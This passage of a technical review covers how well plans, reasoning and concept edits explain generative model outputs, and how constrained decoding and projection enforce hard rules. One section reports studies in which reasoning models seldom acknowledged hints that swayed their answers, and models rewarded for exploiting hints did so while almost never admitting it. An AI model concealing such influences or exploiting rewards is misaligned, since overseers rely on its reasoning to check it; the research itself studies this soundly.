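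As a control, Xu and colleagues reworded the plan without changing its meaning. T2I-R1 then got the colour right much less often (a drop of 0.37, against 0.10 for BAGEL), so some of its large effects may come from sensitivity to wording. T2I-R1's result for left and right is especially doubtful, because including the arrangement in the plan made the correct arrangement only 0.07 more likely than leaving it out.

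SDXL has a simpler problem, which is that it reads only the first 77 tokens of a text, and 93% of the plans were longer. Cutting the plans to fit left 272 of 286 pictures byte-for-byte identical. A user could therefore read, edit and approve a sentence that the image model never receives. When Xu and colleagues moved the details to the end of the plan, after 71 words of filler, the share of pictures with the right colour fell from 67% to 20%, about the same as when the plan mentioned no colour. SDXL is an old model, and BAGEL, which can read much longer texts, did not have this problem.

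*ReasonGen-R1* (2025) reports more encouraging results for another model that reasons before drawing. In its examples, changing an object's properties, the lighting or the background in the reasoning changes the picture to match. The two findings are compatible, since these details are of the same general kind as colour, and the evidence consists of selected examples.

Much of a plan may have no effect on the picture. Xu and colleagues also used prompts that describe something without naming it, and scored the pictures from 0 to 2. BAGEL's own plans, which averaged 131 words, raised the score by 0.40. A 30-word sentence from an unrelated language model raised it by 0.34, while empty photographic advice of the same length as BAGEL's plans lowered it by 0.05. The useful part was mainly the object's name and a few details about its appearance. The plans BAGEL wrote for the 20 scenes also left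 out much of what a user might want explained. None of them placed one object to the left or right of another, and only two contained a number.

### Reading a layout inside a diffusion model

An intermediate step can also predict the output accurately without giving anyone a way to change that output. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi found this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model from 2022 (*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, 2025).

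At every denoising step, the network computes a long list of numbers for each area of the picture. These lists are hard to interpret, so Tinaz and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each list as a combination of a few of 5,120 "concepts". To name the concepts, the researchers generated images from 40,000 prompts and checked which objects appeared where each concept was active. For example, they labeled a concept "dog" if it was active mainly on dogs.

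They then used the active concepts to predict where each object in a new prompt would end up. They measured accuracy as the area shared by the predicted and actual regions, divided by the total area the two cover. This ratio was already about 0.26 at the first step, when the model's guess at the finished image shows nothing recognizable. By the middle of the process, the predictions were close to their final accuracy.

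To test whether these concepts control the layout, Tinaz and colleagues tried to force an object into one quarter of the picture. They strengthened its concept there and weakened it everywhere else:

- inside the chosen quarter: features + β × concept direction
- outside it: features − concept direction

The direction is the pattern of numbers that represents the concept, and β sets the strength. The experiments covered ten objects, such as a dog and a book, in all four quarters of the picture. A separate test added concepts for styles and settings, such as "cartoon", across the whole picture.

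| Stage of denoising | Object in the chosen quarter | Closer to the chosen style | Change in the picture (higher means more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| End | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

Random placement of the object would succeed 25% of the time. Success on style is easier to achieve, because any increase in similarity to the style counts, however small. The pictures hardly changed at the end, so the 78% overstates what the edit achieved.

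Midway through denoising, the features show where the dog will be, but changing them no longer moves it. In one example, strengthening "book" in the upper left turned a teacup into a book but didn't move the large book. This is probably because the partly denoised image already contains the objects, and the network computes their positions from it again at every step. The features then reflect the layout but don't determine it. A map of them would accurately predict the layout for the user, but the explanation "the dog is on the left because this feature is active there" would fail the edit test.

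A different edit might still move the dog. Tinaz and colleagues edited only one part of the network, and other connections carry information around it. They also used a strength of 4,000 at the start and 400 in the middle, and they think better settings could improve the results. Their result doesn't cover changes to the partly denoised image itself, such as those made with PromptPaint's brush.

They expect other diffusion models to behave similarly but tested only this one. Yamamoto and colleagues could also read object placement early on in the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, which supports the part of the result about reading.

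### GenTune's links between words and objects

A more familiar kind of explanation connects each part of a picture to the words that supposedly produced it. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *GenTune*, built such a tool for people who design the settings of games and films. These designers often have a language model expand a short request into a long prompt, then struggle to find the phrase they need to change. GenTune works like this:

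1. A language model expands the request and extracts labels, such as "vintage cars", from the result.
2. An image model generates the picture from the long prompt.
3. The designer clicks on an object. A program outlines it and darkens its surroundings.
4. CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image, compares the outlined object with all the labels. The tool shows the best match and the phrase it came from, and the designer can switch to another label.
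5. The designer asks for a change. The language model rewrites that phrase, and the image model generates a new picture from the same seed. Alternatively, the tool can regenerate only the selected area.

Twenty designers, 15 of them professionals, made four requested edits with GenTune and four with a similar tool that showed the full prompt but no links. They had up to two attempts at each edit. With GenTune they needed an average of 5.3 attempts and 9.2 minutes, compared with 6.8 attempts and 12.5 minutes with the other tool. They also rated GenTune higher for understanding how the prompt related to the picture, for control and for the quality of the result.

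Three designers from two studios then used the tool at work for three days. One finished a job in two hours that they had expected to take eight, although they had to generate more than twenty images to add a giant robot to a layout the client had already approved. The judgements may be somewhat generous, because all the ratings came from the designers themselves, and nine of the 20 in the main study had also taken part in the interviews that shaped the tool.

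One participant said, "The labels help me understand why certain elements appear in the image," but the matching can't show why an element appears. CLIP receives only the finished picture and the list of labels, and it would match "vintage cars" to a photograph of an old car just as readily. If the image model adds a lamp post that the prompt doesn't mention, CLIP still returns the closest label, which suggests a false cause to the designer. Wang and colleagues list such unrequested objects as one source of wrong labels and scenes full of similar objects as another. A designer working on a laboratory crowded with bottles couldn't tell which of several plausible labels was correct.

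Rewriting the phrase and keeping the seed comes much closer to an edit test. When one designer replaced the cars with a tram, the tram appeared, along with unrequested overhead power lines. Another designer tried to replace one blackboard with a painting, and every blackboard changed. When a third added a straw rope to a shrine, the gate in front of the shrine disappeared. These cases suggest that the phrases influence the objects they match and other objects too.

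The study didn't count how often an edit changed the selected object without changing anything else. That count, and a control that rewords the phrase but keeps its meaning, would show how many of the links are causal. Even a link that isn't causal can save a designer from searching through a long prompt, which may account for much of the time that GenTune saved.

### Models that pass through named concepts

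Another approach is to build the explanation into the model. In a concept bottleneck generative model, as *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) describes it, the network first turns its internal numbers z into a list of concepts c that people understand, then produces the output x from that list:

z → c → x

A model for cupcake pictures might have concepts such as "chocolate icing", "round tray" and "seen from above". Training rewards the model both for good pictures and for concept values that match labels in the training data. A user can then change a value, such as switching off "chocolate icing", and generate the picture again. A layout would work much the same way if it were the renderer's only input.

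*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds concepts to existing image generators, including diffusion models, so developers don't have to train a new generator. It reports that its method trains 4 to 15 times faster than an earlier one and steers the output 25% better on average.

The weakness of these models is leakage, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines as concept values carrying information from outside the set of concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces it to values that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A model could learn to give "chocolate icing" a value of 0.91 when the cupcake stands on a wooden table and 0.94 when it stands on a cloth. A user would read both as "chocolate", but the rest of the network could also infer the surface from the difference.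 If the user sets the value to 1, the surface may change as well.

Most research on leakage concerns classifiers, which use the concepts to sort images into categories. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) expresses one form of it as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the value the model computes and Y is the category. I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The inequality means that the model's value for "chocolate" gives more information about the category than the actual presence of chocolate could. Some designs also have a side channel, which carries information about the image to the end of the network without passing through the concepts.

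*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that leakage can cause a correct edit to reduce accuracy, because entering the right value also erases the extra information that the later layers rely on.

A low leakage score doesn't show that a model's concepts explain its output. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found scores of 0.05 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.10 and 0.11 for two others, and almost zero for the last. The last model scores so low because it predicts the category from the image rather than from its concepts, which therefore don't explain the prediction. Only an edit test would reveal that the prediction bypasses the concepts.

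Rounding every value to 0 or 1 closes one route for leakage but also discards information. This is a particular problem for generators, because a short list of concepts can't determine every pixel and the remaining detail must come from outside the list. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this by combining named concepts with unnamed ones that the model discovers during training. A user can push the text towards or away from either kind. The model uses each concept's direction in its own predictions, whereas Tinaz and colleagues had to estimate their directions after training. The named concepts can still explain only the part of the output that passes through them.

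### Does written reasoning explain an answer?

Written reasoning can fail to explain an output because it omits a real cause. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a suggestion that the user favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) ran this test with six kinds of hints. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length is a poor sign of honesty. Chen et al. also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint. The models learned to exploit it but acknowledged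 doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, again including DeepSeek-R1. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training mattered more than its size. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, had already found that models trained to reason describe such influences much more reliably than other models.

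The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because Young classified the same responses in three ways and got results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who sees only the answer gets a much less complete account.

Reasoning can also contain steps that the answer doesn't depend on, so we need to test whether editing the steps changes the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added mistakes to models' reasoning and found that their answers depended on it heavily in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

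In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) linked the influence of intermediate steps to task difficulty. They took questions that the model Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases for school mathematics, 22.3% for general knowledge and 40.9% for a set of hard reasoning tasks. Otherwise the model corrected the error or ignored it.

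A low figure means that the altered step didn't determine the answer. This isn't a defect in itself, because it is good for a model to recover from a planted mistake. But it also means that corrections may have little effect on problems that are easy for the model, so someone using a tool like Hippo to edit its reasoning may not change the answer.

Jia and Mu also found a result similar to that of the diffusion experiment. They could predict fairly well from the network's internal numbers whether it would follow an error, but shifting those numbers in the corresponding direction mostly failed to change what it did.

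Editing the text may make reasoning look more faithful than it is, because the model rereads the altered text when it continues, and this may affect the answer more than the original step did. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares two kinds of edit on puzzles in which the model follows a chain of facts about invented words. One replaces a word in the reasoning. The other leaves the text alone and replaces the network's internal numbers at that word with those from a run in which the step had a different result. In both cases, the answer that should follow was known in advance.

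With the model Qwen3-4B, the text edit produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases and the internal edit in 76.9%, with the widest gap on the shortest puzzles. The internal-edit result is better evidence about whether the steps explain the output, but the text-edit result is the relevant one for users who want to steer the answer, since they do so by editing the text. Both results come from a small model and an artificial task, and an even smaller model scored only 54.8% on the internal edit.

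### Finding the stage where an error entered

A trace that leaves out some causes can still help people find a fault. If the layout has six cupcake boxes and the picture has seven cupcakes, the teacher can conclude that the error occurred after the planning stage, without knowing why the language model drew the boxes where it did.

*UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to find out why image models that reason first so often fail. In its tasks, the model has to work out what to draw. For example, a prompt might describe someone adding and removing objects, and the picture should show the number left. BAGEL's written reasoning reached the right result in 93.4% of cases, but only 17.8% of its pictures were correct. Among the wrong pictures, 75.4% followed correct reasoning that the model failed to carry out, and 5.8% came from faulty reasoning.

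Yang and colleagues then changed the input BAGEL received when it drew the picture. BAGEL's reasoning ends with a summary of what the picture should show, which they could separate from the rest of the reasoning.

| Text that BAGEL received when drawing | Correct pictures |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 6.6% |
| Original prompt, reasoning and summary | 17.8% |
| Summary only | 62.6% |
| A correct summary that people had checked | 69.6% |

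Removing the story and the reasoning produced the largest gain, almost 45 percentage points. Both mention objects and numbers that don't belong in the final picture, and these probably interfere with the summary. Correcting the summary added only 7 points. About 30% of the pictures were still wrong, and those errors came from the drawing stage.

A user who read BAGEL's reasoning would find it correct almost every time and would have no warning that the picture was likely to be wrong. The same reasoning is useful to a developer because it rules out planning as the cause of most errors and suggests looking at how the model passes its plan on. In any pipeline, a good way to locate errors is to replace an intermediate output with one that people have checked, since any errors that remain must come from later steps.

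Errors are even easier to trace in pipelines made of separate programs. *Prompt-Driven Image Analysis with Multimodal Generative AI* (Ahmad, 2025) describes a pipeline that finds an object, outlines it, replaces it and describes the result, saving a file after each stage. In a cluttered scene, an ambiguous phrase led the program to mark the wrong object, the outline spread into the background, and the last edit changed things it should have left alone. The saved files show where such a chain of errors begins. Adding "front object" to the request and raising the detector's confidence threshold removed the false match. In another case, the program replaced only about 85% of a wall with mountain scenery. A user can check the outline to see whether it missed part of the wall or the image model failed to fill the outlined area.

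These examples come from one researcher's case study, which didn't measure how much time keeping the files saves. They also depend on a person being able to judge the results at every stage. Even a clear result only narrows the search to one stage, and finding the cause within that stage means changing its inputs one at a time.

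## How are hard rules enforced, and what do they cost?

A program can enforce a hard rule by blocking forbidden choices while a model writes, or by moving an unfinished result to the nearest one that obeys the rule. Both methods can guarantee valid outputs under certain conditions. They take extra computing time and can make the content worse, because a valid output may be one the model would rarely produce on its own.

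The simplest method is rejection sampling, which means generating an output, checking it and discarding it if it breaks the rule. This leaves the relative probabilities of the valid outputs unchanged. Guo, Tang and Xu (2026) point out in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* that if a share ρ of outputs passes the check, it takes 1/ρ attempts on average to get a valid one. If one in a million passes, that is a million attempts. Rejection is therefore far too slow for the rare events they want to simulate, such as extreme market movements.

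### Blocking forbidden tokens

Constrained decoding avoids wasted attempts by preventing a language model from breaking the rule in the first place. Suppose a model writes the teacher's cupcake layout in JSON, a text format for exchanging data in which one missing bracket can make a file unreadable. At each step:

1. The network assigns a probability to every token, as usual.
2. A checker works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. The resulting list of allowed and forbidden tokens is the mask.
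3. The program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. This is renormalisation.
5. It draws a token from the new probabilities and moves on.

The total in step 4 is the feasible mass, written a. An allowed token with probability p ends up with probability p/a.

Suppose a tray already has two cupcakes. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a comma that would introduce a third cupcake, 0.3 to the bracket that closes the list, and 0.1 to everything else. If the rule allows only the bracket, then a is 0.3 and the bracket's probability rises to 1, so the tray in the layout is certain to have two cupcakes.

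Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, calculate how much masking changes the model's behaviour. They use the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a single step it equals log(1/a), and for a whole text the steps add up:

distortion = average of [log(1/a₁) + log(1/a₂) + … + log(1/a_T)]

The average is over the texts that the masked model produces, and T is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, a step adds nothing if a = 1, about 1.2 if a = 0.3 and about 4.6 if a = 0.01. A rule therefore changes little where the model would have followed it anyway. Brackets, quotation marks and field names that the model didn't expect can add up to a large distortion, even if each is harmless by itself.

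### A valid start with few valid endings

Masking checks whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to write one. Suppose a text starts with A or B, followed by an ending. The model starts with A 90% of the time, but only 1% of its endings after A are valid, compared with 90% after B.

| | Start with A | Start with B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for the start | 0.9 | 0.1 |
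| Probability of a valid ending after it | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the start and a valid ending together | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Share of outputs with masking | 90% | 10% |
| Share of outputs with rejection sampling | 9% | 91% |

Both starts are allowed, so the mask doesn't affect the first choice, and the program still picks A 90% of the time. After A, the mask forces one of the rare valid endings. Rejection sampling would throw away nearly all the texts that start with A, so only 0.009/(0.009 + 0.09), or about 9%, of the surviving texts would start with A.

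If we count the ending as a single step, masking has a distortion of 4.6 after A and 0.1 after B, or about 4.2 on average. Rejection sampling has a distortion of log(1/0.099), or 2.3, the minimum for any method that always obeys the rule. Masking therefore changes the model's behaviour much more than the rule requires.

In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) treat the distribution in the last row as the ideal. They note that calculating it exactly is usually impractical because the program would have to add up the probabilities of all valid endings.

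Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, give a programming example. A developer uses version 2.0 of PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and needs a function that finds the rank of a matrix. Older versions called it `matrix_rank`, but the developer's version has only `linalg.matrix_rank`. The model gives the old name a probability of 57.4% and the new one 19.2%. It gives 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which multiplies a matrix by itself.

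The mask can't block the token "matrix" at the start, since several existing functions begin with it. After "matrix_", the model assigns a 99.59% probability to "rank", which the mask blocks. The most likely remaining token is "power", so masking raises the probability of `matrix_power` from 0.2% to 57.7%. That function exists, so the code obeys the rule but calculates the wrong thing.

### Going back after a wrong turn

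Li, Li and colleagues propose a method that lets the program go back. When the mask blocks "rank", the program recalculates how likely "matrix" should have been, given that `matrix_rank` is forbidden. The probability falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. The program then keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or just under 1%, and otherwise returns to the start and chooses a different token. If the mask had blocked only an unlikely continuation, the probability of "matrix" would have changed little and the program would usually have kept it.

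This provably keeps the output in line with the model's own probabilities, given what the program has learned about the rule so far. The benefit depends heavily on the task. On a test built around outdated function names, accuracy was up to 361% higher than with ordinary masking, and on real GitHub code that uses such functions it was up to 39% higher. On two general programming tests, the largest gains were 8% and 6%. The smaller gains make sense because backtracking helps most when the rule forbids the model's most likely option, which happens less often in ordinary code.

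Going back takes extra computation, but Li, Li and colleagues found that going back a short distance was enough on the two tests with function names. It also can't make up for a model that ranks outputs poorly. Tuccio and colleagues tested a different correction on a small model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Their program drew ten valid outputs, corrected for the bias that masking introduces, and favoured outputs from which the model could reconstruct the input. This improved the results on two tasks but lowered the score for translating English into a written form of sign language from 0.339 to 0.302.

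### Writing a draft first

Reddy and colleagues instead change what the model reads before the program applies the mask. In one example, a model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply only in the form `{"answer": "…"}`. With masking it answers 27, the result of the first step (dividing 81 by 3), rather than the correct answer, 14. The model would normally have begun with a sentence, so the feasible mass is close to zero for the first tokens of the required format.

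Their method, Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding, has two steps:

1. The model answers the question freely, without any mask. This is the draft.
2. The model reads the question and the draft, then writes the final answer with the mask switched on.

The mask is unchanged, so the guarantee still holds. But when conditioned on a draft that ends with the answer, the model is much more likely to produce the required brackets and field names by itself. The feasible mass rises, and in the example the model gives almost all its probability to 14.

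The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An answer counts only if it is correct and in the right format.

| Model size (parameters) | Prompt asks for the format | Masking | Draft, then masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.5% | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 13.3% | 49.4% | 73.9% |
| 3 billion | 59.1% | 73.2% | 84.5% |
| 7 billion | 80.1% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| 8 billion | 76.8% | 80.9% | 83.0% |
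| 14 billion | 91.1% | 86.4% | 95.2% |

The draft helps every model, and the smallest two gain the most. For the largest model, ordinary masking is worse than asking for the format. A capable model already gets such a simple format right most of the time, so enforcing it prevents few errors but still distorts the answers. Enforcement helps more when the format is difficult. In a task that requires answers in formal logic, at most 1% of answers were correct and valid with prompts alone at any model size, compared with 15% to 23% with masking and 18% to 32% with drafts.

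Most of the accuracy loss comes from the mask rather than from mentioning the format in the prompt. On MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, Reddy and colleagues found that describing the format lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and switching on the mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points. They attribute the further loss mainly to low feasible mass.

Extra reasoning, and not only a smaller distortion, may explain some of the gain, because a draft leaves room to work through the problem and a format with a single answer field doesn't. One could test this by giving the masked model a format with a field for its working. Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, however. On GSM8K, the most common of 13 masked answers was right 73% of the time on average, compared with 78% for a single draft.

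The second step mostly copies the drafted answer into the required format, so a smaller model can do it. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the drafts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model formatted them, the pair got about 91% of GSM8K problems right, more than the 14-billion-parameter model did with ordinary masking.

### Training a model to fit the rule

A developer who always needs the same format can train the model for it instead. In Tuccio and colleagues' method, the model produces four valid candidates for each input. An unchanged copy of the original model then scores each candidate by how likely it is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it. Training makes the higher-scoring candidates more likely, without anyone having to supply correct answers.

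The two scores compensate for each other's weaknesses. Rewarding only likelihood can favour generic outputs that leave out information. Rewarding only reconstruction lowered one model's score for finding names in text from 0.752 to 0.597. Using both scores improved on ordinary masking for all three tasks and all three model sizes, by 9.8 points on average.

After training, the model runs as fast as it does with ordinary masking. But the developer has to repeat the training whenever the format changes, so this method suits a fixed format better than one that each user defines. It is also not always the most accurate method. The largest model scored 0.787 at finding names after training, but the untrained model scored 0.857 with beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once and keeps the most likely. Beam search with three candidates takes about three times as much computation.

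### Moving a result to the nearest allowed one

A diffusion model changes all the numbers in an image at every step, so there is no next token to block. A program can use projection instead. For a result x, it calculates

P(x) = the allowed y with the smallest ‖x − y‖²

Suppose two cupcake boxes must fit side by side on a tray of width 1, but their widths are 0.8 and 0.6. Together they are 0.4 too wide, so the nearest widths that fit are 0.6 and 0.4, with 0.2 taken from each box.

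Christopher, Cardei and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation*, project after every denoising step, so that the network can adapt the rest of the result to each correction. They argue that projecting only the finished result can move it far from anything the model learned to generate. To find the nearest allowed point, a solver gradually increases a penalty for breaking the rule until the violation is smaller than a set tolerance.

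The idea extends to text and molecules, which consist of separate symbols. For these, the diffusion model computes probabilities for every position in the sequence at once. The program then looks for the smallest change to these probabilities, measured by KL divergence, that makes the most likely sequence obey the rule.

In one test, the rule required molecules to be new and to pass five filters for groups of atoms linked to toxicity and other problems. No output broke the rule, and the method produced over 3.5 times as many valid, new molecules that passed the filters as the best earlier method. Another test generated images of materials with a chosen percentage of damaged pixels. The training images all came from a single large picture, which lacked many of the percentages users might want. A rule is useful for those percentages because the model has no examples of them to learn from.

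### When projection guarantees a valid result

Christopher and colleagues' guarantee holds for convex rules. A rule is convex if every point on a straight line between two allowed results is also allowed. The tray's width limit is convex because the average of two layouts that fit also fits.

A rule that two cupcakes must not overlap is not convex. The first cupcake may be to the left or right of the second, but halfway between these two layouts, they overlap. A solver that starts from such an overlapping layout may get stuck or settle on a worse solution than necessary.

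Robots have the same problem with obstacles, because a path can go around either side of a pillar but not through it. Christopher and colleagues tested projection on groups of robots crossing shared spaces, and it still worked well. On one type of map, it found a workable plan in all cases with three robots, 96% with six and 93% with nine. A competing method succeeded in 60% of cases with three robots and 45% with nine. Projection did much better, but since it still failed in 7% of cases with nine robots, it enforces a hard rule only if the program checks each plan and rejects the ones that fail.

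Any projection also needs a precisely stated rule. Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026), in *Integration Matters*, point out that many rules have no formula for the boundary between allowed and forbidden results. A program may be able to detect that a car has left the road but unable to calculate the nearest path that stays on it. There is also no exact formula for whether an image's pixels show six cupcakes. The drawing tool in the teacher study avoids this difficulty because an ordinary program places each icon.

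### Correcting noise or correcting the result

Another weakness of projecting after every step is that the early states are mostly noise. Suppose the two cupcake boxes have final widths of 0.45 each. Near the start of generation, with αₜ = 0.1 and σₜ = 0.995, noise values of 1.2 and 0.8 give noisy widths of about 1.24 and 0.84. These add up to 2.08, so projection would subtract 0.54 from each, even though the final widths fit on the tray.

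Li, Alim and Azizan (2025) argue in *HardFlow* that this is unnecessarily strict, because only the finished result has to be valid. Applying the rule earlier can cut off routes to better results. Liang and colleagues add that strong corrections can take an unfinished result outside the range that the network learned to handle. They show this with a model that generates the paths of bouncing balls, using a program that pushes the paths away from collisions during generation, which is a softer method than projection. The balls avoided each other but made sudden, jittery turns that real balls wouldn't make. Each correction has to be larger when there are fewer steps.

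HardFlow applies the rule to the guess at the finished result. It was designed for flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models and also turn noise into data step by step. After each ordinary step, the program computes the guess x̂₀ and finds an allowed version of it, x̂₀′, that stays close to the original. It can also take a second goal into account, such as a short path. It then mixes the noise back in:

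xₜ₋₁ = αₜ₋₁x̂₀′ + σₜ₋₁ε̂

The noisy state may break the rule even though the corrected guess x̂₀′ obeys it. No noise is left at the last step, so the output is the corrected guess itself. Li, Alim and Azizan prove that the output always obeys the rule if any allowed result exists, assuming that the solver finds an allowed x̂₀′. Finding one can be difficult in practice if the rule isn't convex.

The experiments compared the methods on a robot arm and on a ball moving through a maze, adding obstacles that were not in the training data. Each figure comes from 50 trials, and the times are averages for generating one path.

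| Method | Arm: no collision | Arm: time | Maze: no collision | Maze: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6% | 0.06 s | 2% | 0.08 s |
| Soft guidance | 18% | 0.99 s | 88% | 6.7 s |
| Projection at every step | 46% | 0.35 s | 22% | 10.4 s |
| Projection in later steps | 76% | 0.24 s | 30% | 6.2 s |
| HardFlow | 100% | 0.19 s | 100% | 4.1 s |

HardFlow was the safest method on both tasks and faster than the other corrections in the table, but producing a path through the maze still took about 50 times as long as it did without a rule. Fifty successes in fifty trials are compatible with a failure rate of a few per cent. The collisions counted are those during the actual movement, so some failures of the other methods may have happened because the arm or ball didn't follow the planned path exactly.

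On a third task, controlling a simplified fluid, four other methods also stayed within the limits every time, but HardFlow used less energy and took less computing time.

Guo, Tang and Xu instead focus on preserving the model's preferences among the allowed results. They define h as the probability that an unfinished result will end up obeying the rule. In the example with two starts, h is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Their method steers each step towards states with a higher h. With exact values of h, this would give the same distribution as rejection sampling without discarding any outputs. In practice, a second network has to estimate h, and errors in the estimate can let some outputs break the rule.

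### Small repairs can wait until the end

Late corrections work very well on molecules, although they performed poorly in the maze. Models such as AlphaFold 3 use diffusion to predict the position of every atom when proteins and other molecules bind, but their predictions often contain physical errors, such as overlapping atoms. For 26% of the targets in one benchmark, none of AlphaFold 3's five predictions was physically valid.

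Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models*, correct the model's prediction of the finished structure only in about the last 40 of 200 steps. Each correction pushes overlapping atoms apart and repairs bonds, angles and flat rings, with a limit on how far any atom can move. All the resulting structures were physically valid across two models and five benchmarks. The corrections took almost no extra time and left measured accuracy essentially unchanged.

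Corrections made only during the earlier, noisy steps left just 2% of structures valid, because the sampler kept adding noise that was larger than the corrections. Even in the last steps, the network undid about 92% of each correction in its next prediction. The rest accumulated, and by the end the overlap in the network's predictions had fallen by 80%, whereas it rose by 12% in runs without corrections.

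The maze probably differs because it needs a larger change. By the last 40 steps, the structure is almost fixed, and a few atoms have to move by a fraction of their own width. In the maze, a path that runs through a new obstacle needs a different route, which the program has to find while the path can still change.

Liang and colleagues try to reduce the need for corrections through extra training. Their model generates complete results during training, and a program measures how badly each one breaks the rule. This trains the network on its own mistakes, which are missing from ordinary training data. The method makes outputs obey the rule more often but doesn't guarantee that they will.

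### Soft guidance with a rule

A program can also use a rule to compare possible next steps without excluding any of them. *Symbolic Music Generation with Non-Differentiable Rule Guided Diffusion* (2024) does this for piano music. The method works with rules such as a target number of notes or a particular sequence of chords. At each guided step:

1. The program draws up to 16 possible next steps, each with different random noise.
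2. It estimates what the finished music would be like after each one.
3. It scores these estimates against the rule.
4. It continues with the best one.

The program only needs to score a piece of music. It doesn't need a formula for the nearest allowed piece, or a gradient showing how a small change to each note would affect the score. Existing software, such as a chord detector, can therefore serve as the rule.

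On average, the error in the number of notes fell from 2.486 to 0.131. The chord error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong, fell from 0.831 to 0.273. Neither error reached zero, because all 16 candidates may break the rule and the program has to continue with one of them.

Better compliance also slowed generation and lowered measured musical quality. Four pieces took 25 seconds to generate without guidance and more than 20 minutes with 16 candidates per step. With four candidates they took under five minutes, but the error in the number of notes was 0.318. A rough measure of musical quality, based on how closely features such as pitch range match those of real music, fell from 0.918 without guidance to 0.880 with 16 candidates. Selecting strongly for one property can harm others, since a piece can have exactly the right number of notes and still sound bad.

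*Training-Free Guidance Beyond Differentiability* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends this into a tree search. The program keeps several unfinished pieces, generates several next steps for each and continues with the best of these. Exploring more options brings the results closer to the target, but the program may still not find one that meets it exactly.

Conditioning also doesn't guarantee that the output follows a rule. Christopher and colleagues found that a model trained to take a rule as an extra input still broke it. In ControlNet, an edge map influences the image, but the image may not match it.

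### What a rule explains

A hard rule explains why the program allowed or refused an output. A researcher can confirm this by switching the rule off and running the model again from the same seed. In the PyTorch example, the mask is why the code doesn't contain `matrix_rank`.

The rule doesn't explain why the program chose one allowed output over another. It allows both `matrix_power` and `linalg.matrix_rank` because both exist in the developer's version of PyTorch. The program wrote `matrix_power` because the model gave a higher probability to starting with "matrix", and the mask blocked the model's next choice only after "matrix" was written. To understand this, the developer would need to see the model's probabilities as well as the rule.

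If only one option is allowed, however, the rule fully explains the choice, as with most brackets and field names in a strict format. The feasible mass shows how much the rule influenced each step. A value close to 1 means the model's output would almost certainly have satisfied the rule anyway, while a value close to 0 means the rule forced the output away from what the model would normally have written. With projection, the distance between the results before and after each correction gives similar information. A tool could easily record these numbers, and they would be faithful because they come directly from the calculation that changed the output.

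The scores in the music method explain slightly more, because the program uses them to choose among the candidates. They show why the program chose one candidate over the other 15 at a given step, but not why the model generated those 16.

None of these records shows whether an output is correct. The answer `{"answer": "27"}` is valid JSON whether or not 27 is right. A molecule that passes five filters may still be toxic for a reason the filters don't cover. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues draw the same distinction for proteins. A program can use the known sizes of atoms to check whether they overlap, but only an experiment can establish whether the predicted structure matches the real one.

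A rule can sometimes capture part of the meaning, as when a layout must have three trays with two cupcakes on each. But those numbers have to be extracted from the word problem first. If a language model misreads the problem as two trays of three, the program will enforce the wrong rule without exception, and the mistake will be easy to miss because the total is still six cupcakes.

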